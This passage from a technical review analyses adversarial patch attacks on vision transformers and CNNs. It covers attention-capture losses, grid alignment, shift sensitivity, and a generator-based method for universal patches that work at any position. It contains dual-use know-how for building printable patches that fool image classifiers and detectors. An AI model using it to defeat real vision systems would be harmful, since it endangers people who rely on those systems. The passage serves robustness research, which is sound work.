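|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | 7.89 | 3.61 | 1.44 | 3.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.00 | 6.93 | 1.24 | 0.16 |

ResNet-50 is more robust than DeiT-small when the altered pixels are concentrated in one cell, but less robust when they are scattered. The mild variant, which limits how much each pixel can change, gave a similar reversal. When pixels in one cell could change by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, DeiT-small classified 66.8% of images correctly and ResNet-50 51.2%. At 128/255, the figures were 14.5% and 24.6%. Fu and colleagues conclude that a ViT is the less robust model when an attacker changes many of a cell's pixels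 by large amounts, and the more robust one otherwise.

Other groups' results support the conclusion about density. Joshi and colleagues found that ViTs matched or beat ResNets when each of five patches was smaller than a cell. When Lovisotto and colleagues shrank their patch, ViT-B's robust accuracy rose from 0.1% with a full-cell patch to 6.3% with 12×12 pixels and 50.1% with 8×8, a quarter of the cell's area.

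The evidence about perturbation strength is mixed. Gu and colleagues also tested a one-cell patch with changes of at most 8/255 and found the DeiTs slightly more vulnerable, with fooling rates of 4.1% for DeiT-small and 2.9% for ResNet-50. Their results may differ from those of Fu and colleagues because they trained their ResNets with the DeiT recipe, while Fu and colleagues used standard ResNets. Joshi and colleagues also limited the strength of the changes and found ViTs more vulnerable than ResNets once the attack covered five cells, although they give the limit as one grey level in one place and eight in another.

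In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues found that training strongly affected how well models resisted a different patch attack. With four optimised texture patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-small classified 47.7% of images correctly, compared with 19.7% for a ResNet-50 trained in the usual way. They then trained the ResNet with two of DeiT's augmentation methods, including CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. Its accuracy under attack rose to 52.4%, above the DeiT's. Most of the gain came from CutMix, so a model may learn to tolerate foreign patches by seeing them in training. The one-cell results of Gu and colleagues are therefore more informative than comparisons with standard ResNets, because Gu's ResNets had the same training as the DeiTs and were still harder to fool.

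### Why ordinary gradients miss the attention weights

Lovisotto and colleagues asked why earlier attacks had not exploited attention more fully. An attention head outputs AV, the weights A times the values V. When the attacker changes a pixel, the product rule splits the effect on the output into two parts:

d(AV) = (dA)V + A(dV)

The first term comes from changes in how much tokens attend to each other, and the second from changes in what the tokens contain. Lovisotto and colleagues measured the ratio of the attention term to the value term in the gradients of trained models. In the first eight layers of the ViTs and DeiTs, the median ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08, so the attention term was typically about 20 times smaller. An ordinary gradient attack therefore treats the attention weights almost as constants and mainly changes the values. The imbalance was weaker near the output, with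 last-layer ratios ranging from 0.10 for DeiT-B to 0.47 for ViT-S.

The softmax can make the gradient almost vanish even when a large enough increase in the patch's score would capture the query. If a token has weight a, a small rise in its score increases that weight at the rate a(1 − a), which is close to zero when a is near 0 or 1. Suppose a query gives 99% of its weight to one key and splits the remaining 1% evenly among the other 196, including the patch. The patch's weight and the rate are then both about 0.00005.

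Their attack, Attention-Fool, avoids the problem by optimising the scores before the softmax. For head h in layer l, with n queries and the patch's key at position p, the extra loss is the average score

L(h, l) = (1/n) Σ_j s_jp(h, l)

The slope of the loss with respect to each score is always 1/n, however small the attention weight. The attack combines the losses across heads and then across layers with log Σ exp, a smooth version of the maximum, so it can concentrate on the heads that are easiest to capture. It also rescales queries and keys to an average length of one so that heads with large vectors do not dominate. Without this rescaling, the attack hardly worked, and ViT-B stayed correct on about 80% of images. A second version of the loss counts only the class token's query, because only that token goes to the classifier.

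Patch-Fool also rewards attention, but only after the softmax, so its attention term still has small gradients. When Lovisotto and colleagues used the Patch-Fool loss in their own set-up, ViT-B still classified 17.5% of images correctly, compared with 0.1% under their own loss. They used a different optimiser from Patch-Fool's and did not let the attack choose its cell, so this compares the losses, not the complete attacks.

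### Results on ImageNet and on object detection

Lovisotto and colleagues fixed the patch in the top-left cell of 1,000 ImageNet images and took 250 gradient steps. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent. "Attention loss" is the class-token version, and momentum means each step also follows the average direction of earlier steps. Models marked 384 take larger images, so one cell covers only 0.17% of each.

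| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-T | ViT-B | ViT-B-384 | DeiT-T | DeiT-B | DeiT-B-384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 86.4 | 69.4 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary gradient | 55.1 | 0.1 | 13.5 | 31.2 | 19.8 | 36.0 | 58.8 |
| with attention loss | – | 0.3 | 2.6 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 33.7 | 57.2 |
| with momentum | 49.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 13.2 | 1.5 | 16.8 | 41.7 |
| with both | – | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 40.6 |

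The attention loss strengthens the attack in most columns, but momentum alone helps about as much against ViT-B and considerably more against the DeiTs. The ViTs therefore appeared robust to earlier attacks partly because those attacks were weakly optimised.

How the transformers rank against ResNet-50 also depends on the patch being in a corner. When Lovisotto and colleagues moved it to a central cell, ResNet-50's accuracy under attack fell from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B and DeiT-B changed by less than two percentage points under the strongest attack. DeiT-B-384 was then more robust than ResNet-50, at 45.9%, although the patch covered a smaller share of its image.

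The attention loss made little difference in targeted attacks. With momentum, adding it changed the attack success rate from 42.7% to 43.6% on ViT-B, from 75.2% to 77.1% on DeiT-B, and from 4.7% to 4.0% on DeiT-B-384. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two losses. Capturing attention is also not enough for a targeted attack, since the patch's value must still push the model towards one particular class.

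The clearest evidence that capture causes the errors comes from attacks on DETR, a detection transformer that finds and labels multiple objects in an image. DETR runs a CNN over the image and feeds the output to a transformer as tokens. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a 64×64 patch, less than 0.64% of the image, at a fixed position near the top-left corner of each of 100 images. They optimised a separate patch for each image to make DETR miss objects. Because the CNN's windows overlap, there are no sharp cells to align with, so they centred the patch on the region that feeds one chosen token.

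They measured mean average precision (mAP), the standard detection score, which runs from 0 to 100. For the version of DETR built on ResNet-101, an ordinary patch lowered mAP from 54.41 to 31.76, and adding the attention loss for the first transformer layer lowered it to 2.07. The attention loss alone, which ignores DETR's output, lowered it to 2.05. The ResNet-50 version was more robust, with an mAP of 21.03 when both losses were used.

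Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the targeted token's key with the same token's key from the clean image, changing nothing else. On the ResNet-101 version, this raised mAP under Attention-Fool from 2.07 to 48.85, so nearly all the damage from that attack came through a single key. The same replacement barely helped against the ordinary patch, raising mAP from 31.76 to 33.35.

### Did earlier work overestimate the robustness of ViTs?

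Lovisotto and colleagues concluded that weak attention gradients had presumably led earlier researchers to overestimate how robust ViTs are. Their results support this for image-specific patches on a grid cell, but less well for other attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues, whom they cite among those earlier researchers, had tested faint noise over the whole image, and Fu and colleagues also found ViTs more robust when they ran such attacks. With changes of at most 0.1% of the pixel range, DeiT-small was correct on 53.7% of images and ResNet-50 on 35.0%. None of the one-cell attacks were tested with universal patches either, so the earlier finding that ViTs resist those better remains open.

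ViTs still look very safe in tests that use patches made on CNNs. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) pasted ready-made patches from ImageNet-Patch into images and tested other models on them. The attacks succeeded 0.71% of the time on ViT-B/16 and 0.67% on Swin-Tiny, compared with 7.04% on ResNet-50 and 4.49% on MobileNet-V2. These results are direct evidence that finished CNN patches transfer poorly to ViTs, but they reveal little about patches made on the ViT itself. Such a patch can defeat ViT-B on almost every image while covering a tenth of the area.

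### Later confirmation and revision

Patch attacks on ViTs are now usually explained as attention capture. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a paper on defences, even defines such an attack as one that increases the attention weights in the patch token's column of the attention matrix A.

The argument about gradients has also held up for an attack without a patch. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) attacked DETR with faint noise over the whole image, optimised to disrupt attention. Targeting the attention scores before the softmax lowered mAP from 42.1 to 0.97, while applying the same objective after the softmax lowered it to 7.96.

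Their results also show that capture is only one way to exploit attention. The noise that gave 0.97 pushed each object's tokens towards attending to everything equally. Reversing the order of the attention scores or shuffling them worked almost as well, while random noise of the same strength left mAP at 39.9. Detection seems to fail whenever attention no longer reaches the right places, whether or not it concentrates on one token.

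This result complicates a finding in *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in images. ViT-base was less vulnerable to gradient attacks when its last-layer attention was spread over more tokens. Both results can be true if a model can work well with broad attention that it has learned, but fails when an attacker forces its attention to become uniform.

Whether one token can capture attention also depends on the type of attention. Newer detectors often use deformable attention, in which each query reads only a few locations that it selects. No key is common to all queries, so a single adversarial token cannot capture them all. Jayasundara and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Alam and colleagues that overcomes this limit with two patches, one of which redirects nearby queries to the other.

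Swin appeared immune to single-cell patches, but not to larger ones. Shao reports attack success rates between 59.5% and 99.6% on Swin-B, depending on patch size, with patches at random positions. The smallest of these patches cover about 10% of the image, about 20 times the area of a single 16×16 cell, so the two results do not conflict. Small attention windows may well limit the effect of one adversarial token but still fail against a patch that fills many cells.

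## What alignment means and whether an attack needs it

Shao argues that the grid kept patch attacks on ViTs from being practical in the physical world. That argument depends on what happens when a patch is not aligned with the grid, and on whether the attacker prepared the patch for that position.

### The geometry

A patch is aligned when its edges fall exactly on the edges of grid cells. If the cells are 16 pixels wide, an aligned square patch with a side of 16n pixels fills n² cells and touches no others. If the same patch is off the grid both horizontally and vertically, it fills only (n − 1)² cells and touches (n + 1)² in total.

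| Side in pixels | Share of a 224×224 image | Cells filled, aligned | Cells filled, unaligned on both axes | Cells touched, unaligned on both axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 48 | 4.6% | 9 | 4 | 16 |
| 64 | 8.2% | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| 80 | 12.8% | 25 | 16 | 36 |

Small patches lose the most from misalignment. A 16-pixel patch that is off the grid on both axes never covers a whole cell, while an 80-pixel patch covers at least 16 whole cells in any position. A patch whose side is not a multiple of 16 can't be aligned. The 50-pixel patches of the ImageNet-Patch collection, for example, cover nine whole cells at best and only four in about two thirds of positions.

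The grid offset of a patch is the distance, from 0 to 15 pixels on each axis, between its top-left corner and the nearest cell corner above and to the left. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (Ercan, 2026) defines the same quantity for the whole grid and calls it the patch-grid phase. Of the 16×16 = 256 possible offsets, one is aligned on both axes, 30 are aligned on only one, and 225 are aligned on neither. A 16×16 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 209×209 = 43,681 positions, of which 14×14 = 196, or 0.45%, are aligned. The share is about the same for larger patches.

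Alignment is a simple yes-or-no property only for the plain ViT and DeiT. It is harder to define for Swin. Swin's input grid has four-pixel cells, so one random position in 16 lines up with it. But Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) point out in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* that Swin's attention windows and token merging have their own fixed borders. A patch can therefore be aligned at the input and unaligned deeper in the network.

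### Why one pixel matters

Shifting a 16×16 adversarial patch one pixel to the right could eliminate its effect, even though the patch still covers 15/16 of its original grid cell. After the shift, the patch embedding multiplies each pixel of the patch by the weight previously applied to its right-hand neighbour.

A one-dimensional example shows how much this can change. Suppose a cell is four pixels wide, the background has the value 0.5 everywhere, and one entry of the token has the weights (1, −1, 1, −1). The background alone gives 0. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) gives

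1·1 − 1·0 + 1·1 − 1·0 = 2

If the pattern moves one pixel to the right, the cell contains (0.5, 1, 0, 1) and the result is

1·0.5 − 1·1 + 1·0 − 1·1 = −1.5

The response changes sign even though three quarters of the pattern is still in the cell. It falls less when the weights and pattern are smoother. For example, the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) also give 2 on the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), and after a one-pixel shift they give 0.5 + 1 − 1 − 0 = 0.5.

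The two cases differ even more at the real cell width of 16 pixels. The table shows how a cell responds to fine stripes (alternating ones and zeros) and to one broad stripe (eight ones, then eight zeros). For each pattern, the weights are +1 where the unshifted pattern is 1 and −1 where it is 0.

| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine stripes | 8 | −7.5 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
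| One broad stripe | 8 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 | −4 |

A real patch mixes coarse and fine detail, and a token has hundreds of entries with different weights. After a small shift, some entries barely change while others reverse, so the token vector changes direction. Patches optimised for a single position look like noise, which suggests that they behave more like the fine stripes. However, a shift may not remove all of a patch's effect. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) presents a defence that shifts the image several times, and acknowledges that some shifted copies may stay partly aligned.

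After a shift of exactly 16 pixels, by contrast, the token is the same as before apart from its position vector. Rojas-Gomez and colleagues prove the general rule for images that wrap around at the edges. If the cells are L pixels wide, shifting a row of pixels can produce only L different sets of tokens, and further shifts just move the same tokens to new positions. In two dimensions, 16-pixel cells give 256 sets, one for each grid offset.

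Attacks on real models show the same periodicity. In *SmoothShift*, Chen, Ouyang and Wu (2026) attacked three vision-language models, which answer questions about images, by adding faint noise to the whole picture. They then shifted the attacked picture, wrapping it around at the edges. In one example, a shift of three pixels restored the correct answer, but a shift of 14 pixels, the width of one grid cell in that model, did not. Across all three models, most shifts weakened the attack considerably, but accuracy under attack dipped again at shifts of one and two cell widths. Shifting clean pictures changed accuracy little. Because the noise moved with the picture, the shift mainly changed the noise's position relative to the grid.

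### Convolutional networks also lose exact shift invariance

A layer is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and a classifier is shift-invariant if shifting the picture leaves its answer unchanged. CNNs are sensitive to small shifts, although people often credit them with both properties. A convolution that moves one pixel at a time is equivariant except near the border, but CNNs also skip positions to make their internal maps smaller. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, attributes this sensitivity to these downsampling steps, which violate the sampling theorem's condition by discarding positions without first removing the fine detail that the remaining positions cannot represent.

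The steps of a CNN's successive layers multiply. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) gives the total step of the CNN InceptionResNetV2 as 60 pixels, so exact invariance holds for only one in 60² = 3,600 shifts. ResNet-50 has a total step of 32 pixels, so for it exact invariance holds for one shift in 1,024. The ViT's grid is finer by this count, since the contents of its tokens repeat at one shift in 256, although the position vectors still change. The ViT differs in taking its whole 16-pixel step at once, on raw pixels, whereas a CNN takes several small steps and extracts features between them.

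Studies disagree on whether ViTs or CNNs are more sensitive to translation in practice. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, describe ViTs as more sensitive to small translations than standard CNNs. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), which covers hundreds of trained models, reports that ViTs are often more translation-equivariant than CNNs after training. The size of the shift may explain part of the disagreement. The Lie derivative measures the response to a vanishingly small shift, and Michaeli and Soudry found that ViT-Base did better than Swin and two hybrid models under shifts of up to one pixel. Under shifts of up to six whole pixels, ViT-Base degraded more than Swin and one of the hybrids. They did not include an ordinary CNN in that comparison.

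Such shifts leave the prediction unchanged for most photographs anyway. Michaeli and Soudry moved each picture by a random whole number of pixels, and a small hybrid transformer called XCiT kept its prediction for 91.4% of them. When an adversary chose the worst shift of up to six pixels, the model's accuracy fell from 82.0% to 70.9%. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding (2023) reports a larger drop for another transformer, Twins, from 80.57% to 62.40% under shifts of a few pixels.

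Ercan measured the influence of the grid more directly, on models that label every pixel of a picture. Averaging the predictions over four grid offsets raised the overlap between predicted and true regions by 0.8 to 1.4 points out of 100, so the offset has a clear but small effect on these models. They were trained on photographs that show objects at all sorts of offsets, whereas a patch optimised at a single offset has not been adapted to any others.

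### Shao's argument

Shao reasons in four steps:

1. Earlier patch attacks on ViTs all relied on patches aligned with the grid.
2. A shift of a single pixel ruins such a patch, as Gu and colleagues had shown.
3. In the physical world, nobody can count on a patch lining up with the grid.
4. The earlier attacks were therefore confined to digital images, and physical attacks need patches made in a way that allows for misalignment.

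The point about the physical world is sound. Even if a printed patch appeared upright and at exactly the right size, a random position would align it with the grid less than 0.5% of the time. In practice, distance and angle also change its size and shape. If an 80-pixel patch appears 5% too large, its far edge is four pixels out of place, so no placement can line up the whole pattern.

The statement about earlier attacks is mostly true of the main experiments. Lovisotto and colleagues, for instance, say their attack works at any location as long as the patch lines up with the model's cells. But Gu and colleagues also tested patches at random positions, in the same paper that Shao cites for the one-pixel result. And Croce and Hein had already compared aligned and unaligned patches directly in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022).

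The single-cell attacks were also image-specific, which was another obstacle to physical use besides alignment. The attacker needed the finished picture before making the patch, but a physical sticker has to be made before the camera takes the picture. Landing the sticker exactly on the grid would not solve this problem.

That leaves the one-pixel result, which carries most of the argument.

### What happened when Gu and colleagues moved finished patches

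Gu and colleagues optimised a patch for one image and one cell, moved it without changing its pixels, and recorded how often it still fooled the model. They did this with one-cell patches and, in an appendix, with patches 112 pixels wide. The fooling rates in per cent for some of the shifts were:

| Patch side | Shift in pixels | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
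| 16 | 1, one axis | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 16 | 16, one axis | 0.31 | 8.43 | 0.46 | 29.15 |
| 16 | 32, one axis | 0.48 | 4.26 | 0.56 | 18.19 |
| 16 | 16, both axes | 0.35 | 4.97 | 0.49 | 21.23 |
| 112 | 4, one axis | 6.25 | 5.25 | 11.25 | 12.75 |
| 112 | 16, one axis | 5.75 | 34.5 | 11.5 | 54 |
| 112 | 64, one axis | 6 | 22 | 9.5 | 30.75 |
| 112 | 16, both axes | 4.5 | 18.5 | 9 | 33 |

A one-pixel shift ruins the patch on DeiT-small, but it ruins the patch on ResNet-50 at least as thoroughly, so the fragility is not specific to ViTs. It was also known before ViTs existed. In *LaVAN* (2018), Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg produced confident targeted errors for 75 of 100 combinations of image, target class and location, and found that moving the noise by one pixel brought back the original class with high confidence.

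Only the DeiTs become somewhat vulnerable again when the patch lines up with another cell. Gu and colleagues describe such patches as still highly effective, but this overstates the result for DeiT-small, which the patches fooled 61.5% of the time in their original cells and only 8.43% of the time one cell away. The effect also fades with distance, even though the patch embedding gives the same result in every cell. However, the position vector and the part of the picture that the patch covers change, and a patch tuned to one place may depend on both.

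The share of the effect that survives a shift depends on which images the percentages cover, which Gu and colleagues do not restate for the shift tests. If the tests include every image that both models classify correctly, a one-cell shift preserves about 14% of the original effect on DeiT-small and 46% on DeiT-tiny. If they include only images on which the unshifted patch had worked, it preserves 8% and 29%. The appendix does not settle which images were used, but its rates are all multiples of 0.25%, which suggests 400 test cases and a margin of error of about two percentage points for the lowest rates. In either case, the patches lost more than half of their effect, and the contrast between the DeiTs and the ResNets remains.

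The tests with large patches distinguish between two possible reasons why a shifted patch fails: it fills fewer cells, or its pixels no longer match the model's weights. An aligned 112-pixel patch fills 49 cells, and after a four-pixel shift along one axis it still fills 42. Patches of this size fool DeiT-small almost every time when they stay in place, but after the shift the fooling rate was 5.25%. Mismatched weights can explain that drop, but the lost coverage can't. Part of the 5.25% probably comes from hiding a quarter of the picture.

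Striding does not fully explain the ResNet results. A 32-pixel shift equals ResNet-50's total stride, so its layers could process the patch itself much as before, but the shifted patch fooled the model only 0.48% of the time. This is probably because a CNN's overlapping filters mix the patch with its surroundings from the first layer on, and the surroundings change when the patch moves. In a ViT, an aligned patch enters the first attention layer as the same token regardless of what is next to it.

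### Patches made for an unaligned position

The one-pixel test changes two things at once. It moves the patch out of alignment with the grid and away from the position the attacker optimised it for. Gu and colleagues do not report the reverse test, in which a patch optimised off the grid moves onto it. If the attack fails because the patch has left its optimised position, that patch should fail too.

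However, one-cell patches at random positions fooled DeiT-small 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% for aligned ones. These patches must have been optimised at those positions, because finished patches moved off the grid had almost no effect. Misalignment therefore lowers the fooling rate by about a fifth when the attacker knows the patch's position in advance.

The pixel counts help explain why misalignment makes the attack moderately weaker. An aligned patch controls all 768 pixel values behind one token. If the patch is shifted by eight pixels on both axes, it controls 192 of the 768 values behind each of four tokens. The attacker can still choose the same number of values but has less control over any single token, so it is harder to make one token capture attention.

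A patch can work without filling a cell. Lovisotto and colleagues shrank their patch to 14×14 pixels and kept it in the top-left corner, which left a strip of the original picture along two sides of the cell. With this smaller patch, ViT-B was correct on 1.9% of images and DeiT-tiny on 2.3%. DeiT-B was more resistant and was correct on 24.2%, up from 13.1% when the patch filled the cell.

Croce and Hein compared aligned and unaligned patches most directly. They tested 16×16 patches at all 196 aligned positions and at the 169 positions centred on a corner where four cells meet, which is as far from aligned as a patch can be. For each image and each type of position, they ran 20 gradient steps at every position, kept the 20% of positions with the highest loss, and optimised those for another 480 steps. DeiT-small's robust accuracy on 1,000 images was 0.0% for both types of position.

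This shows that an attack on a ViT does not need alignment, but it does not show that alignment gives no advantage. The attacker could choose the best of many positions for each image, and a score of zero would hide any remaining difference. On average, the aligned patches reached a much higher loss on DeiT-small, which agrees with the gap Gu and colleagues found at random positions. The size of such gaps also depends on the strength of the attack. With the same optimiser, Croce and Hein reduced DeiT-B's accuracy to 0% using a patch fixed in the top-left corner, where Lovisotto and colleagues had left it at 13.1%.

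The ranking was reversed for XCiT, whose robust accuracy was 6.7% against aligned patches and 4.9% against unaligned ones. XCiT classified 4.1% of the 1,000 images correctly under both attacks, so unaligned patches alone succeeded on 26 images and aligned patches alone on eight. The advantage of unaligned patches is small but unlikely to be due to chance. XCiT builds its tokens with a stack of convolutions, so its cells have no sharp borders that a patch could match. Croce and Hein also tested models trained to resist faint noise and found no consistent pattern. DeiT-small was correct on 24.7% of images with aligned patches and 22.5% with unaligned ones, while ResNet-50 was correct on 15.3% and 17.4%.

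### Three different claims about alignment

The statement that patches for ViTs must be aligned can mean at least three things:

- A finished patch fails when someone moves it off the grid.
- No patch can work in an unaligned position.
- No single patch can work at every grid offset.

The evidence supports the claim about moving a finished patch, provided that the attacker optimised it for one image and one position. The claim is misleading as a statement about ViTs in particular, because patches on CNNs fail in the same way. It does not extend to patches optimised over many positions. In *LaVAN*, Karmon and colleagues also tried this approach, choosing a new random image and location for every gradient step, and the resulting noise worked on different images and in different places. They used a CNN, so their result does not show whether the approach also works on ViTs.

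A patch can work in an unaligned position. The fooling rate was 47.9% at random positions, and Croce and Hein measured a robust accuracy of 0.0% with patches centred on cell corners.

These experiments don't show whether a single patch can work at every offset, because the attackers made a new patch for each image and position. That question matters for a printed patch, whose pixels cannot change when the camera moves. Making such a patch is probably difficult, because the same pixels must produce harmful tokens in 256 different arrangements. The attacker can reduce the number of arrangements by repeating pixels, but this leaves fewer values to choose. In the cells it fills, a patch of one plain colour produces the same pixels at every offset but has only three values to choose, while a pattern that repeats every four pixels has 16 arrangements and 4×4×3 = 48 values. A larger patch makes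 it easier to work at every offset because it fills several cells wherever it lands.

Shao's own results count against the claim for large patches. A universal patch 80 pixels wide, placed at random positions, made ViT-B/16 predict the target class for 97.1% of images. If the positions were spread evenly over the 256 possible offsets from the grid, the patch can't have failed completely at more than about seven of them. At 48 pixels the success rate was only 6.7%, so the claim may still hold for small universal patches.

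Shao's conclusion is therefore partly right. Patches optimised for one aligned position were unsuitable for printing, and a physical attack needed patches prepared for misalignment. But the one-pixel result shows only that an attacker has to plan for different positions. It gives no reason to think that the usual way of optimising a patch, by gradient steps on its pixels, cannot produce patches that work at different positions.

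### Grid offset and location in the scene

A patch's grid offset is easy to confuse with its location in the scene, such as in the centre or a corner, or on the main object or beside it. Moving a patch by 96 pixels changes its location but not its offset, because 96 is a multiple of 16. Moving it by one pixel changes the offset while leaving the location almost the same.

Lovisotto and colleagues compared a patch in a corner cell with one in a central cell. Both were aligned with the grid, so the comparison tested sensitivity to location but not to grid offset. Location made little difference to ViT-B and DeiT-B under their strongest attack. Under a plain gradient attack, however, DeiT-B classified 36.0% of images correctly with the patch in the corner and 44.2% with it in the centre. The finding that ViTs are insensitive to location therefore depends partly on the attack.

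The largest study of patch position, *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025), is also about location. It introduced PatchMap, a dataset of ResNet-50's responses to ready-made patches at different positions. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi scaled the ten universal patches from ImageNet-Patch to 50, 25 and 10 pixels and pasted them at every second pixel of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. At the most effective position for each image, one of the 50-pixel patches caused errors in 84% of the images that ResNet-50 otherwise classified correctly. At random positions, the same patch caused errors in 39%. Placing it where another network was most confident of seeing an object raised the rate to 46%.

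The sweep may be less complete than the description suggests. The full plan has about 19 billion placements, but Kimhi and colleagues report running 110 million. They say they left out placements that would extend beyond the frame, but this could explain only a small part of the difference.

PatchMap can't show whether alignment matters, because it tests patches on ResNet-50, which has no 16-pixel input grid. It also can't show how one-pixel shifts affect ResNet-50, because the sweep moves in two-pixel steps, as does the network's first layer. Kimhi and colleagues plan to add ViTs in a later release. On a 16-pixel grid, two-pixel steps would cover 64 of the 256 offsets, enough to compare success at different offsets within the same part of the scene.

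## G-Patch, a generator trained to make a patch that works at any position

A printed patch has fixed pixels, which must work wherever the patch lands. Shao proposed G-Patch, a method for finding such pixels, in the same paper that raised the alignment problem. G-Patch trains a small network, the generator, to output the patch, and pastes the patch at a new random position at every training step. Attackers had already used generators against CNNs, but for other reasons.

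### What generators were for on convolutional networks

The earlier attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to make more convincing images.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, used this contest to make patches that look natural. Their attack, PS-GAN, starts from a seed patch, such as a hand-drawn scrawl on a traffic sign, and alters it until it fools the victim. The training objective has three parts:

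min_G max_D L_GAN + λ L_patch + γ L_adv

L_GAN is the adversarial loss between the generator G and a discriminator D, which is trained to tell patched pictures from clean ones. L_patch penalises changes to the seed, and L_adv rewards errors by the victim model. A separate CNN with Grad-CAM locates the spot where the patch should do the most damage. The patches cover about 1.6% of the picture.

The natural look made the attack weaker. On ImageNet pictures, the victim's accuracy was 25.0% under PS-GAN, 6.3% under the method of Brown and colleagues and 4.7% under LaVAN. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the limit on changes to the seed, PS-GAN also reached 4.7%. The generator was also faster. Once trained, it produced a patch in about 0.11 seconds, while the two older methods took 72 and 82 seconds because they optimised each patch from scratch.

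In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues set out to make universal patches that look like flowers. They trained a GAN on 945 flower pictures and then froze it. The attack searches for 128 input numbers that make the frozen generator produce a flower which causes the victim model to predict the target class. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) lists TnT among attacks that use a pretrained GAN to improve a patch's appearance.

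Neither attack needed a generator to handle changes in position. PS-GAN's printed patches lowered a traffic-sign classifier's accuracy from 86.7% to 17.2% in photographs taken from different angles and distances, although PS-GAN was trained without random placement. Doan and colleagues optimised their flowers in the lower-right corner, then tested one on a CNN at nine positions, including the other corners and the centre. The CNN assigned the target class to 91.8% to 96.5% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, depending on the position.

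Doan and colleagues suggest that a natural-looking patch keeps working after being moved better than a noise patch does. Their flower patches were also universal and covered 10% to 20% of the picture, which could explain the result equally well. They tested nine widely spaced positions, so their results don't cover single-pixel shifts. Still, a patch for a CNN could evidently be moved a long way and keep working without being trained for that.

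### How G-Patch is trained

G-Patch has no seed picture and no requirement to look natural. One training step works as follows:

1. A vector of random numbers goes into the generator, which has five convolutional layers. The first layer turns the vector into a small stack of feature maps, and the later layers enlarge and refine them.
2. A final function limits the brightness of the output, which is the patch p.
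3. A simple routine pastes p at a random position in a training picture x.
4. The victim, for example ViT-B/16, computes the probability of the target class for the patched picture.
5. The gradient of that probability's logarithm passes back through the victim and the pasted pixels to the generator. Only the generator's weights change.

The function in step 2 is

Th(x) = k·tanh(x) + k

Since tanh runs from −1 to 1, the patch's values lie between 0 and 2k. The default k = 0.5 allows the full range from 0 to 1, so the generator always produces valid pixel values without clipping. The function is a smooth S-curve, equal to 2k/(1 + e^(−2x)), although Shao calls it a threshold layer.

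The pasting routine makes a mask M that is 1 inside the patch's square and 0 elsewhere, and then computes

T(p, x) = M·p + (1 − M)·x

For a patch 80 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, the top-left corner can be at any of 145 positions along each axis. The routine chooses among all 21,025 combinations with equal probability, so training covers the 256 grid offsets almost evenly, and the patch is aligned in only about one step in 200. Brown and colleagues also rotated and resized their patch during training, while Shao's routine changes only its position.

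The paper prints the loss as

L = log(softmax(Pr(ŷ | T(p, x))))

where ŷ is the target class. A training program normally makes a loss smaller, and doing that here would defeat the attack. The logarithm of a probability is negative and rises towards zero as the probability approaches 1, so minimising L would make the target class less likely. The program must instead maximise L or minimise −L.

Pr in the formula must stand for the model's raw scores, because the softmax turns raw scores into probabilities. If Pr already stood for probabilities, a second softmax would flatten them. With 1,000 classes, even a probability of 1 for the target would become e/(e + 999), or 0.27%.

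With the sign corrected and the average over pictures and positions written out, the goal is to find

θ̂ = argmax_θ E_{x, l} [ log Pr(ŷ | x with G_θ(z) pasted at l) ]

where z is the random vector, l the position and θ the generator's weights. Apart from the missing rotations and changes of size, this is the objective that Brown and colleagues used in 2017. The difference is that gradient steps now change the weights of a network that draws the patch, whereas before they changed the pixels themselves.

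The generator never receives the image being attacked, so it produces a universal patch rather than one adapted to that image. The training objective doesn't reward variety either, so the generator can produce nearly the same patch whatever its random input. After training, the attacker keeps the best patch and no longer needs the generator or the victim model.

Shao calls the design "GAN-like" and the victim the discriminator, but the resemblance to a GAN is slight. As Shao points out, the victim's weights never change, so the two networks don't train against each other. The victim also doesn't classify patches as real or fake, and the generator has no real patches to imitate. In PS-GAN, by contrast, the discriminator keeps learning while the generator trains. G-Patch is closer to ordinary white-box optimisation, except that it trains a network to produce the pixels instead of optimising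 them directly. *Designing Physical-World Universal Attacks on Vision Transformers*, the 2024 workshop version of the paper, calls the generator a "sub-network" and reports an ablation in which direct optimisation failed at random locations.

### Success rates at random positions

Shao attacked three publicly available models that had been through ImageNet training. For each model and patch size, the generator trained for 40 epochs (passes through the training pictures), and Shao kept the best patch. The targeted attack success rates, in per cent, were:

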